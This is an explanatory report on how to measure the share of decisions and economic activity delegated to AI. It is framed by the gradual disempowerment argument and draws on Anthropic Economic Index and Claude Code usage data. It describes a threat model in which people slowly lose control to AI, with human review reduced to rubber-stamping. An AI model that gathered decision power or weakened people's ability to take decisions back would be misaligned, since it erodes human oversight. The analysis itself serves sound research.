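# Measuring How Much Decision-Making and Economic Activity Is Delegated to AI

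## Why measure AI's share of decisions

AI's decision share is the fraction of a specified set of decisions that AI systems make. The set could be a bank's loan approvals in one year, a city's rulings on parking appeals, or an air force's choices of target. Calculating the share also requires a rule for which decisions count as AI's and how much weight each one carries. Interest in measuring it comes mostly from the worry that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government little by little, by leaving more work and choices to AI, without any AI system seizing power. This is called gradual disempowerment.

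A gradual loss of human influence over decisions would have no clear date. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about armed forces, where human control could shrink so subtly that nobody notices until it is gone. Detecting the loss earlier would require many years of figures, and those figures would have to change when people lose influence and only then. Many figures about AI, including the best-known ones, don't meet that second requirement.

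### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gave the worry its name and its standard statement. The paper starts by asking why large institutions serve people at all. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce things that people want, though nothing guarantees it. People steer them partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. According to the paper, however, most of the steering is unintended and happens because the institutions cannot run without people's work, money and cooperation.

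Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Firms grow, ship and brew coffee because people have money to buy it, and people have money mainly because firms need their work. States also need people to pay taxes and serve as clerks and soldiers, and a police officer can refuse an order. A government funded by oil revenue instead of taxes depends less on its citizens and has less reason to listen to them. Culture has so far depended on people to hold and spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them.

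Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to others. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, people may have no other work to move to, and institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them. This can happen without anyone planning it. A company that has a person check every purchase is slower than a rival that doesn't, and an army that waits for human approval is slower than an enemy that doesn't. Managers and ministers hand over one decision after another, each for sensible reasons, and those who refuse lose ground.

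Kulveit and colleagues think people might not be able to stop this even if they noticed it, because systems such as the economy and politics would undermine one another's defences. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying. A government can tax those companies and pay the workers an income, but that moves the problem from the economy into politics, because citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

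The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off and may get richer, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is harder to detect, since growth, crime rates and public services could all look excellent. David Duvenaud, a co-author, compared it in an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025) to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but a huge new source of wealth grew up mostly without them, which records of acreage and titles would not have shown.

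All of this is an argument about incentives, not a measurement, and people have raised serious objections to it. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Raymond D, 2025), by one of the paper's two lead authors, lists several: people could invest in AI and keep pace with it, well-behaved AI could help solve the problem, or prosperity could grow faster than humans' share of it shrinks. The crux is probably whether rights survive once nobody needs the people who hold them. Pensioners do no paid work and still vote, own houses and get hospitals built, but they live in societies that need most of their other members. Raymond D expects that property rights will not hold by default once that stops being true, and complains that many existing models assume they will.

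### What Kulveit and colleagues would measure

The paper proposes indicators for each of its three domains.

- Economy: labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP, as a category separate from both labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make; how much money AI systems spend without supervision; and how wealth divides between AI-heavy industries and those that still run on people.
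- Culture: how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI and how much from people; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; changes in the way culture gets passed on; how well the most capable models can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or invent an ideology; and the influence that AI systems already in use have on their users.
- Politics: the complexity of legislation, as a stand-in for whether people can understand it; the part AI plays in legal processes, policy-making and the security services; and how well the traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

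Kulveit and colleagues want similar figures for research and education. They also want someone to monitor where one kind of power turns into another, for example by tracking AI's involvement in lobbying and financial regulation.

Most of these would measure how much AI there is. AI's share of GDP could rise for decades in a country whose citizens stayed firmly in charge, and laws could get more complicated without any AI involvement in drafting them. The last item, whether democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, is closest to the actual worry but has no obvious unit. Across the field, things that are easier to count tend to be less closely related to influence.

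A deeper difficulty, which the authors admit, is that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points". Someone who builds a thermometer can check it against melting ice, but nobody can say how well any economy serves what people want, so there is nothing to check the indicator against. If labour's share of US GDP fell from 60% to 45%, economists would know that wages had lost ground, but not how much less say people had. Oil states offer only a partial comparison, because AI could also take over drafting laws and policing, which oil cannot do.

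Picking a starting year doesn't solve this problem. David Krueger, another co-author, says in *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* (2026) that one could argue the process is already under way through advertising, corporate media and money in politics, so it is unclear how far back to go. A series that began with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would treat the world of 2022 as normal.

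There is also little data on people's influence, as opposed to their use of AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Who's in Charge?* that researchers had done little empirical work on how AI use affects human empowerment. They studied one form of individual empowerment, which they chose because it was tractable.

### Adoption, delegation and disempowerment

Much of the confusion comes from treating adoption, delegation and disempowerment as the same thing. Adoption is how many people or organisations use AI for any purpose. Delegation is leaving a task or choice to an AI system. Disempowerment is people's loss of the ability to change outcomes that matter to them, including the ability to take back delegated decisions.

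Suppose a firm sells booking software to dentists, and AI writes all of its code. The firm has fully adopted AI and fully delegated its programming. But the owners still choose which products to sell and what to charge, and they can switch AI suppliers next month if their current one raises its prices or its model gets worse. They have lost hardly any ability to change outcomes that matter to them, and have quite likely gained some, because they can now afford to build things they couldn't before.

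Suppose that after three years the code has become so tangled that only one supplier's model can maintain it, and the last employee who could read it has left. The model drafts the product plan, and the owners approve it. The firm still uses AI and AI still writes 100% of the code, so neither figure has changed, even though the owners can no longer reject much.

Even in the good version of this firm, its former programmers may see things differently. They could once refuse to build something, or walk out, and the owners had to care because they needed the work done. Kulveit and colleagues expect that leverage to vanish. A claim about disempowerment therefore has to specify whose influence shrank and over what, because "humans" is often too coarse a category.

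The example is realistic. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). This figure measures how much of the coding was delegated to AI, but it doesn't show who decided what the code was for.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same distinction in general terms. They argue that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. An investigator could check for each of these. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a different way of dividing disempowerment, by Bales, in which AI systems exercise power over people, undermine people's power to get what they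 want, or play the key role in settling humanity's future. AI's share of decisions bears most directly on the third form, and it could stay low while the other two got worse.

The difference between handing over tasks and handing over control was disputed publicly in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that executives elsewhere objected. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he said the reporting had blurred the distinction between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a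 cancer drug. That distinction is fair, but it is hard to maintain when many tasks are added together, because ten thousand tasks completed in a welfare office make up a good part of how the state treats its citizens.

### What a user count leaves out

In 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI announced that its models had passed one billion active users and two million businesses, CTV News reported. These are about as strong as adoption figures get, and they show that AI has reached a large part of humanity very fast and is not just a tool for specialists.

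The number of AI users tells us almost nothing about who makes decisions. A student who asks for a synonym and a shop owner who lets the model pick suppliers and set prices each add one to the total. A business counts once whether it uses AI to tidy its emails or to choose whom to hire. OpenAI added that people use the technology more deeply as they gain confidence in it, which may well be true, but a count of users can't measure this. The count also leaves out some of the people AI affects. A woman whose bank rejects her loan application on an AI system's recommendation may never have used a chatbot, and she has more at stake in that decision than most users have in theirs. The count must also level off once nearly everyone who wants to use AI does so, though people could still be delegating more every month.

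The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many of the proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. Everyone could use AI to write all of their code without losing power in any important sense, and many people would see that as good news, perhaps rightly. Collins has long argued for giving AI more decisions because statistical prediction beats human judgement in some domains, but in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026) he still sees a point at which competition pushes people out entirely.

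The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with other evidence. Researchers could interview people who use AI in a given trade, or ask them whether they feel disempowered. They could also test whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who prompts a model and picks from the results. Other suggestions include formal measures of power and tests that insert cases human reviewers ought to flag. The post warns against measuring only the options people have, because someone with a remote control for the universe would have little power if the buttons had no labels. None of these methods fully solves the problem. Self-reports, for example, could miss disempowerment, since the owners of the dental software firm might feel content despite it.

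The objection holds against most of the list that Kulveit and colleagues drew up, and they had already more or less conceded it by listing how to tell beneficial augmentation of human abilities from problematic displacement of human influence as an open research question. Adoption and delegation figures are still useful because they show where to look. If hardly anyone in a trade, or in the institutions around it, leaves anything to AI, then AI delegation isn't the reason people are losing influence there. A rise in delegation becomes alarming when other changes accompany it, such as a higher cost of switching supplier or a fall in the number of people who could still do the job.

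### The work involved

Raymond D sets out the measurement problem as a series of tasks, each of which leans on the ones before it.

1. Choose which features of the world are relevant, meaning those that would change if people were losing influence.
2. Find ways to measure them, or to approximate them where direct measurement is impossible.
3. Forecast what values they might take in future.
4. Build a representative portfolio of indicators. This includes working out what is important but hard to measure, and how to allow for its absence.
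5. Fit the indicators to the people who will use them. Governments need figures they can read and act on, and some governments may themselves have reasons to want less human influence.
6. Act on the figures without spoiling them.

The last task is hard because a measure stops working once people aim at it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose a regulator required human approval for nine in ten of a bank's lending decisions. The bank could comply by paying someone to click "approve" all day. Such rubber-stamping, meaning human approval without the scrutiny that could have led to refusal, would improve the official number without changing the outcomes for applicants. Raymond D thinks red tape against gradual disempowerment is basically doomed in the long term but "pretty crucial in the short term", provided someone can work out which barriers are both useful and feasible.

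## Defining a decision, attributing it and weighting it

To calculate AI's decision share, an analyst has to settle four things: what counts as one decision (the unit), which decisions go into the total (the denominator), how much of each decision to credit to AI (attribution), and how much each decision counts (the weight). The calculation itself is short:

AI's decision share = sum of (weight × AI's part) ÷ sum of weights

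AI's part ranges from 0, if people made the decision, to 1, if AI did. Both sums include every decision in the denominator. If every weight is 1, the result is a plain count. Each of the four choices can change the result substantially even when nothing in the world has changed.

### The unit

In 2007 Brian Wansink and Jeffery Sobal asked 154 people how many decisions they made each day about eating and drinking. The average answer was 14.4. They then asked the same people how many decisions about when, what, how much, where and with whom went into a typical meal. Multiplying those answers by the number of meals, snacks and drinks each person had in a day gave an average of 226.7. Wansink and Sobal attributed the difference to "mindless" decisions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions*, it more likely arose because people give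 higher estimates when a question is split into parts. An app that only chose what its user ate could account for most of that person's food decisions or perhaps a fifth of them, depending on how the analyst asked the question.

The main candidates for a unit of AI decision-making are the case, the transaction and the choice within a task. A case is, for example, one parking appeal or one application for housing benefit. Institutions already keep records of cases, and each case has an outcome that affects a particular person. But a case can contain dozens of choices, and AI may have made all but the last. Transactions are easy to count and have a price, but a trading program can split one order into a thousand transactions, and many important decisions involve no payment.

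Counting the choices made within a task comes closest to capturing how people and AI divide work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes a classifier that lists the meaningful decisions in a coding session and credits each one to the user or to Claude, which lets the company separate planning from execution. The weakness of this method is that the result depends on which decisions count as meaningful. A classifier that lists twice as many small execution choices will credit a larger share of decisions to AI in the same session.

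The available data sometimes limit which unit researchers can count. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined what customers' AI agents were doing, but the researchers couldn't reliably link separate requests into sessions, so they counted tool calls, which are single actions such as running a piece of code or sending a message. Software engineering made up nearly half of these calls, perhaps partly because coding agents edit files repeatedly. The researchers acknowledge that work with many steps is over-represented.

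*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes that researchers record the whole sequence in which a person hands over part of a task, inspects the output and perhaps takes the work back, because a final label such as "delegated" would omit these steps. This is convincing for a laboratory study, but nobody can add up such sequences across a country. For a series meant to run for decades, the case is probably the best unit, as long as someone also breaks down a sample of cases into individual choices.

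### The denominator

AI makes new decisions as well as taking over existing ones. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), the developers of an AI model of that name report on their own use of AI agents while building it. Participants judged that 151 of 455 completed AI-assisted tasks (33.2%) would have been infeasible without AI. If AI makes choices within such tasks, its share of all decisions rises, even though it has not taken over any decisions that people used to make.

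An analyst who cares about displacement could therefore fix the denominator in advance, for example by counting only the kinds of decision a welfare office made in 2020. But a fixed set would leave out new kinds of decision, even if they came to matter more than the old ones.

Another option is to list only a few important decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers disclose which consequential go/no-go decisions they reserve for people, such as approving large training runs, deploying a model internally or shutting agents down. An outsider could check every entry on such a list, and a company couldn't dilute it with thousands of trivial approvals, but the company could omit decisions it would rather not disclose. Choosing which research questions to pursue might never come up as a go/no-go decision, so the proposal covers that kind of direction-setting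 separately.

### Who decided

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 applications for one job. AI ranks them, managers read the top 20, and they hire one person. If each vacancy counts as one decision, credited to whoever made the final choice, AI's share is zero. If each applicant counts as one decision, AI alone decided 980 of the 1,000, or 98%, because no person read those applications. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) analyses a hiring process of this kind and finds that people do exercise judgement after the ranking, but only over the candidates who made it through.

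The final-choice rule has the advantage that someone is usually answerable for the final choice, and records often show who it was. But it can give a very different answer from a rule that credits whoever proposed the option. The *Atria Dawn* developers asked participants about both. For methods and parameters, AI proposed the option in 64.6% of decisions and made the final choice in 9.2%, while people made the final choice in 85.5%. For goals, people made the final choice in 93.4%. These figures are self-reported, and people may well remember themselves as more in charge than they were. The developers also worry that each human decision now rests on more agent work than one person can inspect, so human reviewers could end up able only to approve it.

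Partial credit is a third possibility. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models an organisation that blends an AI recommendation with one from a process it has validated independently:

final decision = a × AI recommendation + (1 − a) × reference recommendation

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. If AI recommends putting 80% of a fund into shares, the reference process recommends 50%, and a is 0.3, the fund puts in 59%. Dixon uses the formula to work out how much authority AI should get, but an analyst could instead solve it for a to infer AI's part in a decision from the outcome. This fails when the two recommendations agree, since any value of a then gives the same result. It also fails for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to hire a candidate, because the outcome has to vary by degree. The biggest problem is that it needs a reference process that still works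 without AI, which an organisation may give up once it relies heavily on AI.

### Inform, shape and act

A simpler scheme grades how far AI's role in a decision goes, which is called its decision authority level. Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026) applied three levels to personal finance in *From Information to Delegation*. They collected about 1.5 million messages that 6,304 people in the US and India sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025.

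The researchers split long sessions into about 505,000 conversations, each on a single topic. They used one model to find the conversations about money, then a list of keywords to keep only those that mentioned a financial product or service. That left 5.1% of the US conversations and 6.3% of the Indian ones. They then used a second model, a fine-tuned version of BigBird, to label each conversation with one or more of 12 intents, such as comparing products or planning a budget. Every intent except creating content, such as an email or code, belonged to one of the levels.

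| Level | AI's role | Example of a request | US | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Gives facts or explanations | How does compound interest work? | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape | Analyses or advises | Should I refinance? | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| Act | Carries something out for the user | Transfer £500 to John | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The percentages are shares of the finance conversations, and they add up to more than 100% because one conversation can have several intents. Delegated execution (the Act level) was very rare, with roughly 60 conversations across both countries. Nearly all of these were requests with exact instructions. Requests that also left some of the choice to AI, such as finding the best savings account and moving the money there, rounded to 0.0% in each country.

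Counting only that intent would put AI's share of these financial decisions at about zero, but counting Shape as well would put it at more than half in the US. The actual share depends on what people did with the advice, which chat logs don't show.

The levels also don't separate deciding from doing. Someone who tells a chatbot to transfer £500 to John has made every choice, yet the request ranks as Act. Someone who asks which mortgage is best and signs up for whatever the chatbot names has left nearly everything to AI, but that request ranks as Shape. An older scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) summarises, avoids the problem by rating automation separately for acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The transfer to John would score high on carrying out the action and zero on choosing it.

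There are reasons to treat the numbers with care. The participants opted in and were paid, and 58.2% of the Americans and 89.4% of the Indians were between 18 and 34. On test examples, the intent classifier scored 70.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of correct labels it found. That is respectable for 12 overlapping categories, but a few dozen errors could double the Act figure or reduce it to zero.

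Bilal and colleagues also had so few real examples of the Act intents that they used another AI model to write 82% to 96% of the training examples for each intent. The classifier may therefore have learned how a language model phrases delegation, and could miss cases where people phrase it differently.

The data are also more than a year old, so they work better as a baseline than as a description of the present. OpenAI announced a way to buy things inside ChatGPT only in September 2025, midway through the study period, so the rarity of Act probably reflects what chatbots could do as well as what people wanted from them.

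### Count and value

Weights matter most when AI handles many small decisions and few large ones. Suppose an organisation makes 9,900 decisions worth $50 each, of which AI makes 95%, and 100 decisions worth $1 million each, of which AI makes 2%. AI's share is then about 94% by number of decisions and 2.5% by value.

| | Decisions | Made by AI | Total value | Value decided by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
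| Small | 9,900 | 9,405 | $495,000 | $470,250 |
| Large | 100 | 2 | $100,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,407 | $100,495,000 | $2,470,250 |

AI's share of the decisions is about 94% by count and about 2.5% by value. If AI took over eight more of the large decisions, its share by value would rise to about 10%, but its share by count would barely change. If it took over every remaining small decision, its share by count would rise to 99%, but its share by value would stay at about 2.5%.

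Counting decisions requires no judgement about what each one is worth, and it shows how often people who deal with the organisation will meet an AI decision. Stake weighting, which counts each decision in proportion to what depends on it, is a better guide to who controls the outcomes. It also depends less on how an analyst divides up decisions. Splitting a $1 million purchase into 20 choices of $50,000 leaves its total weight unchanged, but a plain count would record 20 decisions instead of one.

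### Stakes other than money

Weighting decisions by money is convenient because the amounts are already numbers, but a $50 cut in benefits can matter more to a family than a $1 million order does to a large manufacturer, and a custody ruling has no price. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, instead grades the consequence of an error. The consequence is low if the error stays internal and someone can correct it, medium if it reaches outsiders at moderate cost, and high if it causes legal, financial, safety or reputational harm. Nobody knows how many medium errors equal a high one, so an analyst who uses such grades should report AI's share separately for each grade, even though this gives up a single headline number.

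Irreversibility should be recorded separately, because disempowerment includes losing the ability to take decisions back. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, while 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. These figures are somewhat reassuring, though 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and most such emails hardly matter. Stopping a tenant's benefits is formally reversible, but the tenant may have lost the flat before the decision is reversed.

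The number of people a decision affects also matters. A bank that sets a minimum credit score makes one decision that can settle thousands of loan applications. A count of applications attributes nearly all the decisions to whoever applies the minimum, even if AI set it and clerks apply it, or people set it and AI applies it. Weighting each decision by the number of people it affects reflects the importance of setting the minimum, but an analyst then has to avoid counting the same effects again in each application. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) stresses that the people affected may never have delegated anything, so weights based on a decision's importance to the bank could leave out its effects on them.

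### Small choices that settle a large one

Some outcomes don't appear in the denominator because nobody decided them. In the 1950s a passenger railway served Ithaca, New York, in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so many people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The line closed in May 1959, which dismayed travellers. They had only been choosing how to make each trip, but together their choices closed the railway. The economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions", as Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts. He pointed out that the same customers might have voted against closing the line if anyone had asked them.

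Delegation to AI could make this more common, because one model can make the same small choice for many people. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests that named no product, such as adding a database to a project. The agent picked Stripe in 64 of the 70 payment answers that named a clear choice. A newer model, given the same test in *What Fable Actually Chooses* (2026), picked Stripe 21 times out of 21. Ong and Vikati sell such analyses to software vendors, and they can't tell whether the agent favours a product for its quality or because it came up often in training. Leaving the choice to the agent is a trivial decision for one developer, but thousands of developers doing so could determine which company handles payments for new software.

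Shopping agents show a similar pattern. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI models choose from eight products on a mock shopping site. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, against about 25% for two rival models, and some brands of stapler never sold. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, purchases shifted substantially between products, and the model's preference moved from the bottom row of the page to the top. These are 2025 models in a simplified shop, so the particular preferences have probably changed. But a model update can redistribute sales even if nobody at the developer has a view on the products.

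Even a value-weighted decision share would count each of these purchases at the price of one watch. An analyst could add a measure of concentration, such as the fraction of AI's choices that go to the most popular option, and report how many models made those choices. If a thousand shoppers leave their purchases to AI, its decision share is 100% whether they use fifty models or one. But if they all use one model, a single company's update can change what all of them buy at once.

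## Reading delegation from AI usage records

Companies that run AI models keep records of what people ask for and what the models do, so they can observe delegation more directly than anyone else. Anthropic has published figures from its records since early 2025 as the Anthropic Economic Index. The Index shows in fair detail how people divide work with Claude. It shows much less about how much of the economy's work goes to AI, and almost nothing about whether people could take that work back.

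### From conversations to percentages

For the January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat website. It drew another million records from its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Both samples came from one week in November 2025.

Anthropic's researchers don't read the sampled conversations, for privacy reasons. Claude reads them, using a tool called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio). Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out the steps:

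1. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers all of them for every conversation.
2. The tool tallies answers that are numbers or multiple choice. It groups similar open-ended answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster.
3. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
4. The researchers receive only the tallies and descriptions.

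The Index also matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. In November 2025 the most common task on Claude.ai was modifying software to correct errors, at 6% of conversations. The match doesn't measure how much work a conversation involved, since fixing one typo and overhauling a whole program can both count as debugging.

To measure delegation, Claude gives each conversation one of five labels, or none if nothing fits. Two of the labels count as automation:

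- Directive: the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.
- Feedback loop: the user hands over a task and sends corrections as needed, for example by asking for a more casual version of an email.

The other three count as augmentation:

- Task iteration: the user and Claude work on something together.
- Learning: the user asks for information or an explanation.
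- Validation: the user asks for feedback on their own work.

The difference between a feedback loop and task iteration is small, but it determines whether a conversation counts as automation or collaboration. Someone who asks for an email, then a warmer tone, then a shorter ending could plausibly fit either category.

### Automation rose and then fell back

| Data from | Directive, Claude.ai | Automation, Claude.ai | Augmentation, Claude.ai | Automation, API |
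|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% | not covered |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | not stated | 44% | 53% | fell sharply |

The main finding of the September 2025 edition was that the share of directive conversations rose from 27% to 39%. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found the rise across a wide range of occupational categories, so a change in the mix of tasks doesn't explain it. They suggested instead that better models might need fewer follow-up requests, or that people might have learned through practice to hand over whole tasks. They thought the first explanation would put more workers at risk of displacement, while the second would favour workers who adapt well.

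Three months later augmentation was ahead again. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and a memory that persists between chats, had drawn people into more collaborative work. But part of the reversal may come from changes in the model used to label conversations. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with an older Claude model, automation's share was 45% instead of 49%. That four-point gap is as large as the fall in automation from August to November, and Anthropic used yet another model to label the November data. The company says that such switches usually have modest effects. The seven-point fall in directive conversations is harder to attribute to a change of model, though the directive share was still higher than in the first edition.

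With a million conversations, random sampling error is only about a tenth of a percentage point, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the labels. A one-point move like the latest one isn't worth interpreting. (The February percentages for Claude.ai come from a summary of the March 2026 edition, Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026).)

Changes in who uses Claude can also move the series. In that March edition, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to give directive requests. An influx of new users could therefore raise the automation share without any individual delegating more. The sample week also overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users, and with student holidays in some countries.

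### Business use and the agents inside it

The API figures are higher because software sends most of the requests. A company that uses Claude to sort incoming invoices writes the instruction once and runs it thousands of times without a person in the conversation. In November 2025, 64% of API records were directive, twice the share on Claude.ai.

API automation then "decreased sharply" in February 2026, which would be surprising if businesses were delegating more. Anthropic gives no cause in the main text of the March edition. PPC Land, a trade publication, attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. That is probably right, and the report describes a likely mechanism. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had grown to a large share of the API sample. It splits a job into many small requests, and the Index labels each one separately because Anthropic can't link API requests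 into sessions.

Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to add a login page. The agent might send forty requests to read files, change lines or look at error messages, and thirty-nine of them would contain no new instruction from a person. A classifier of how the user is working with Claude then has little evidence to use. Anthropic writes that augmentation in the API rose only slightly. If automation fell sharply at the same time, most of its lost share must have gone to records that fit none of the five labels. In that case, the indicator fell partly because agents were doing more.

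Splitting the figures by product can also hide the overall trend. An earlier Anthropic study of 500,000 coding interactions, excerpted in beSpacific's *Anthropic Economic Index*, put automation at 79% in Claude Code and 49% on Claude.ai. If both products had the same number of interactions, the combined share would be 64%. If Claude Code then tripled in volume while automation fell five percentage points on both products, the combined share would rise to 66.5%, even though the published figure for each product had fallen. This could happen, because coding has been moving from Claude.ai to the API. Measuring a single trend therefore requires weighting the products by volume.

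### How much the user leaves open

A more basic flaw in the automation label is that it covers tasks that leave Claude hardly anything to decide, such as translating a paragraph into French. Anthropic addressed this in January 2026 by adding a separate rating, from 1 to 5, of how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude.

The June 2026 edition applied this rating to the outputs of conversations. Calculations, translations and short answers to questions scored lowest, while websites, games and presentations scored highest, because each involves many choices the user never specifies. Anthropic then compared Claude Code with its chat product and Cowork, another agent product. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and 0.37 points higher on average. About a third of that gap arose because people used Claude Code to make different things, and the rest because they delegated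 more when making the same things.

Blog posts show the difference most clearly. The requests were similar, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a post took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt. Users have fewer natural points to step in with an agent because it can take many steps without their input, whereas a chat stops after every reply.

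Claude Code sessions also use Anthropic's most capable models far more often, but that explains only part of the gap. Among conversations that used Sonnet, a mid-range model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. But this comparison doesn't account for differences between users, and people who choose a coding agent may already be more willing to delegate. If Anthropic is right, an employer could increase delegation by moving its staff from a chat window to an agent, even if the model didn't improve and nobody decided to trust it more.

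The ratings are rough. The step from 2 to 3 may not be as big as the step from 4 to 5, so 0.37 points has no clear meaning on its own. Anthropic tested this rating and others introduced in January against a human researcher's judgement on a small set of transcripts. It describes them as right about direction but not exact.

Users can do more work in conversations where Claude also does more. In conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn as in those about the tasks of the worst-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

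As of mid-November 2026 the June edition appeared to be the latest, since Anthropic had last updated the Index's dashboard on June 26.

### Who decided in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code comes closest to measuring AI's decision share directly. It covered about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's classifier credited each decision to the user or to Claude. It also separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

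On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic summarizes this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. That summary is fair but slightly understates Claude's role, because 30% of the planning decisions is a lot to leave to an agent.

Combining the two percentages into one decision share requires knowing how many decisions of each kind there were. In a session with ten of each, Claude would have made 11 of the 20, or 55%. With ten planning decisions and forty execution decisions, it would have made 35 of 50, or 70%. The division between planning and execution also doesn't neatly separate important decisions from minor ones. The choice of programming language counts as execution, yet a firm may have to keep using that language for a decade. And since the classifier credits each decision to either the user or Claude,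 one of them gets full credit even when Claude proposes a plan and the user accepts it with a single word.

The study also measured how much Claude did between instructions. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average, sometimes over a hundred. It took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

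Claude did more per prompt for people who knew the subject than for novices. Claude rated each user's expertise from how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to check, and who corrected whom. Expertise meant knowledge of the task, so an accountant who didn't know Python could count as an expert by stating exactly which reconciliation rules a script had to enforce.

| | Novice | Expert |
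|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per prompt | about 5 | about 12 |
| Claude's words per prompt | about 600 | about 3,200 |
| Verified success in sessions that hit trouble | 4% | 15% |

A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged it successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Of all sessions with novices, 15% were verified successes, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, while other users did so 5% to 7% of the time.

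These results count against treating delegation as a measure of lost control. The people who handed over the most work per instruction were those best able to specify what they wanted and notice when it went wrong, yet an index based on actions per prompt would rank them as the most dependent on AI. The pattern is also compatible with the finding that long-standing Claude.ai users are less directive, because a person can give the agent a lot of work per instruction and still redirect it often.

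A more useful warning sign would be a decline in the advantage of expertise. Anthropic notes that this would suggest models had started to supply the judgement that users now bring. Users might welcome this because novices would get better results, but human judgement would have less effect on the outcome. The study provides a baseline for the advantage of expertise but no trend in who decides, because the 70% and 20% are averages over all seven months. The work itself changed during that time, with the share of sessions spent fixing broken code falling from 33% to 19% and the estimated value of an average session rising by 27%.

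The expertise results are partly circular, because models read the same transcript to judge both the user's expertise and the outcome. A user whose session goes smoothly has fewer occasions to be corrected and may look more expert as a result. The requirement for hard evidence reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Anthropic could check some labels against automatic logs, and over 90% of sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. There is no similar check for the labels of who made a decision. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger reference model on a majority of sessions, and that the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

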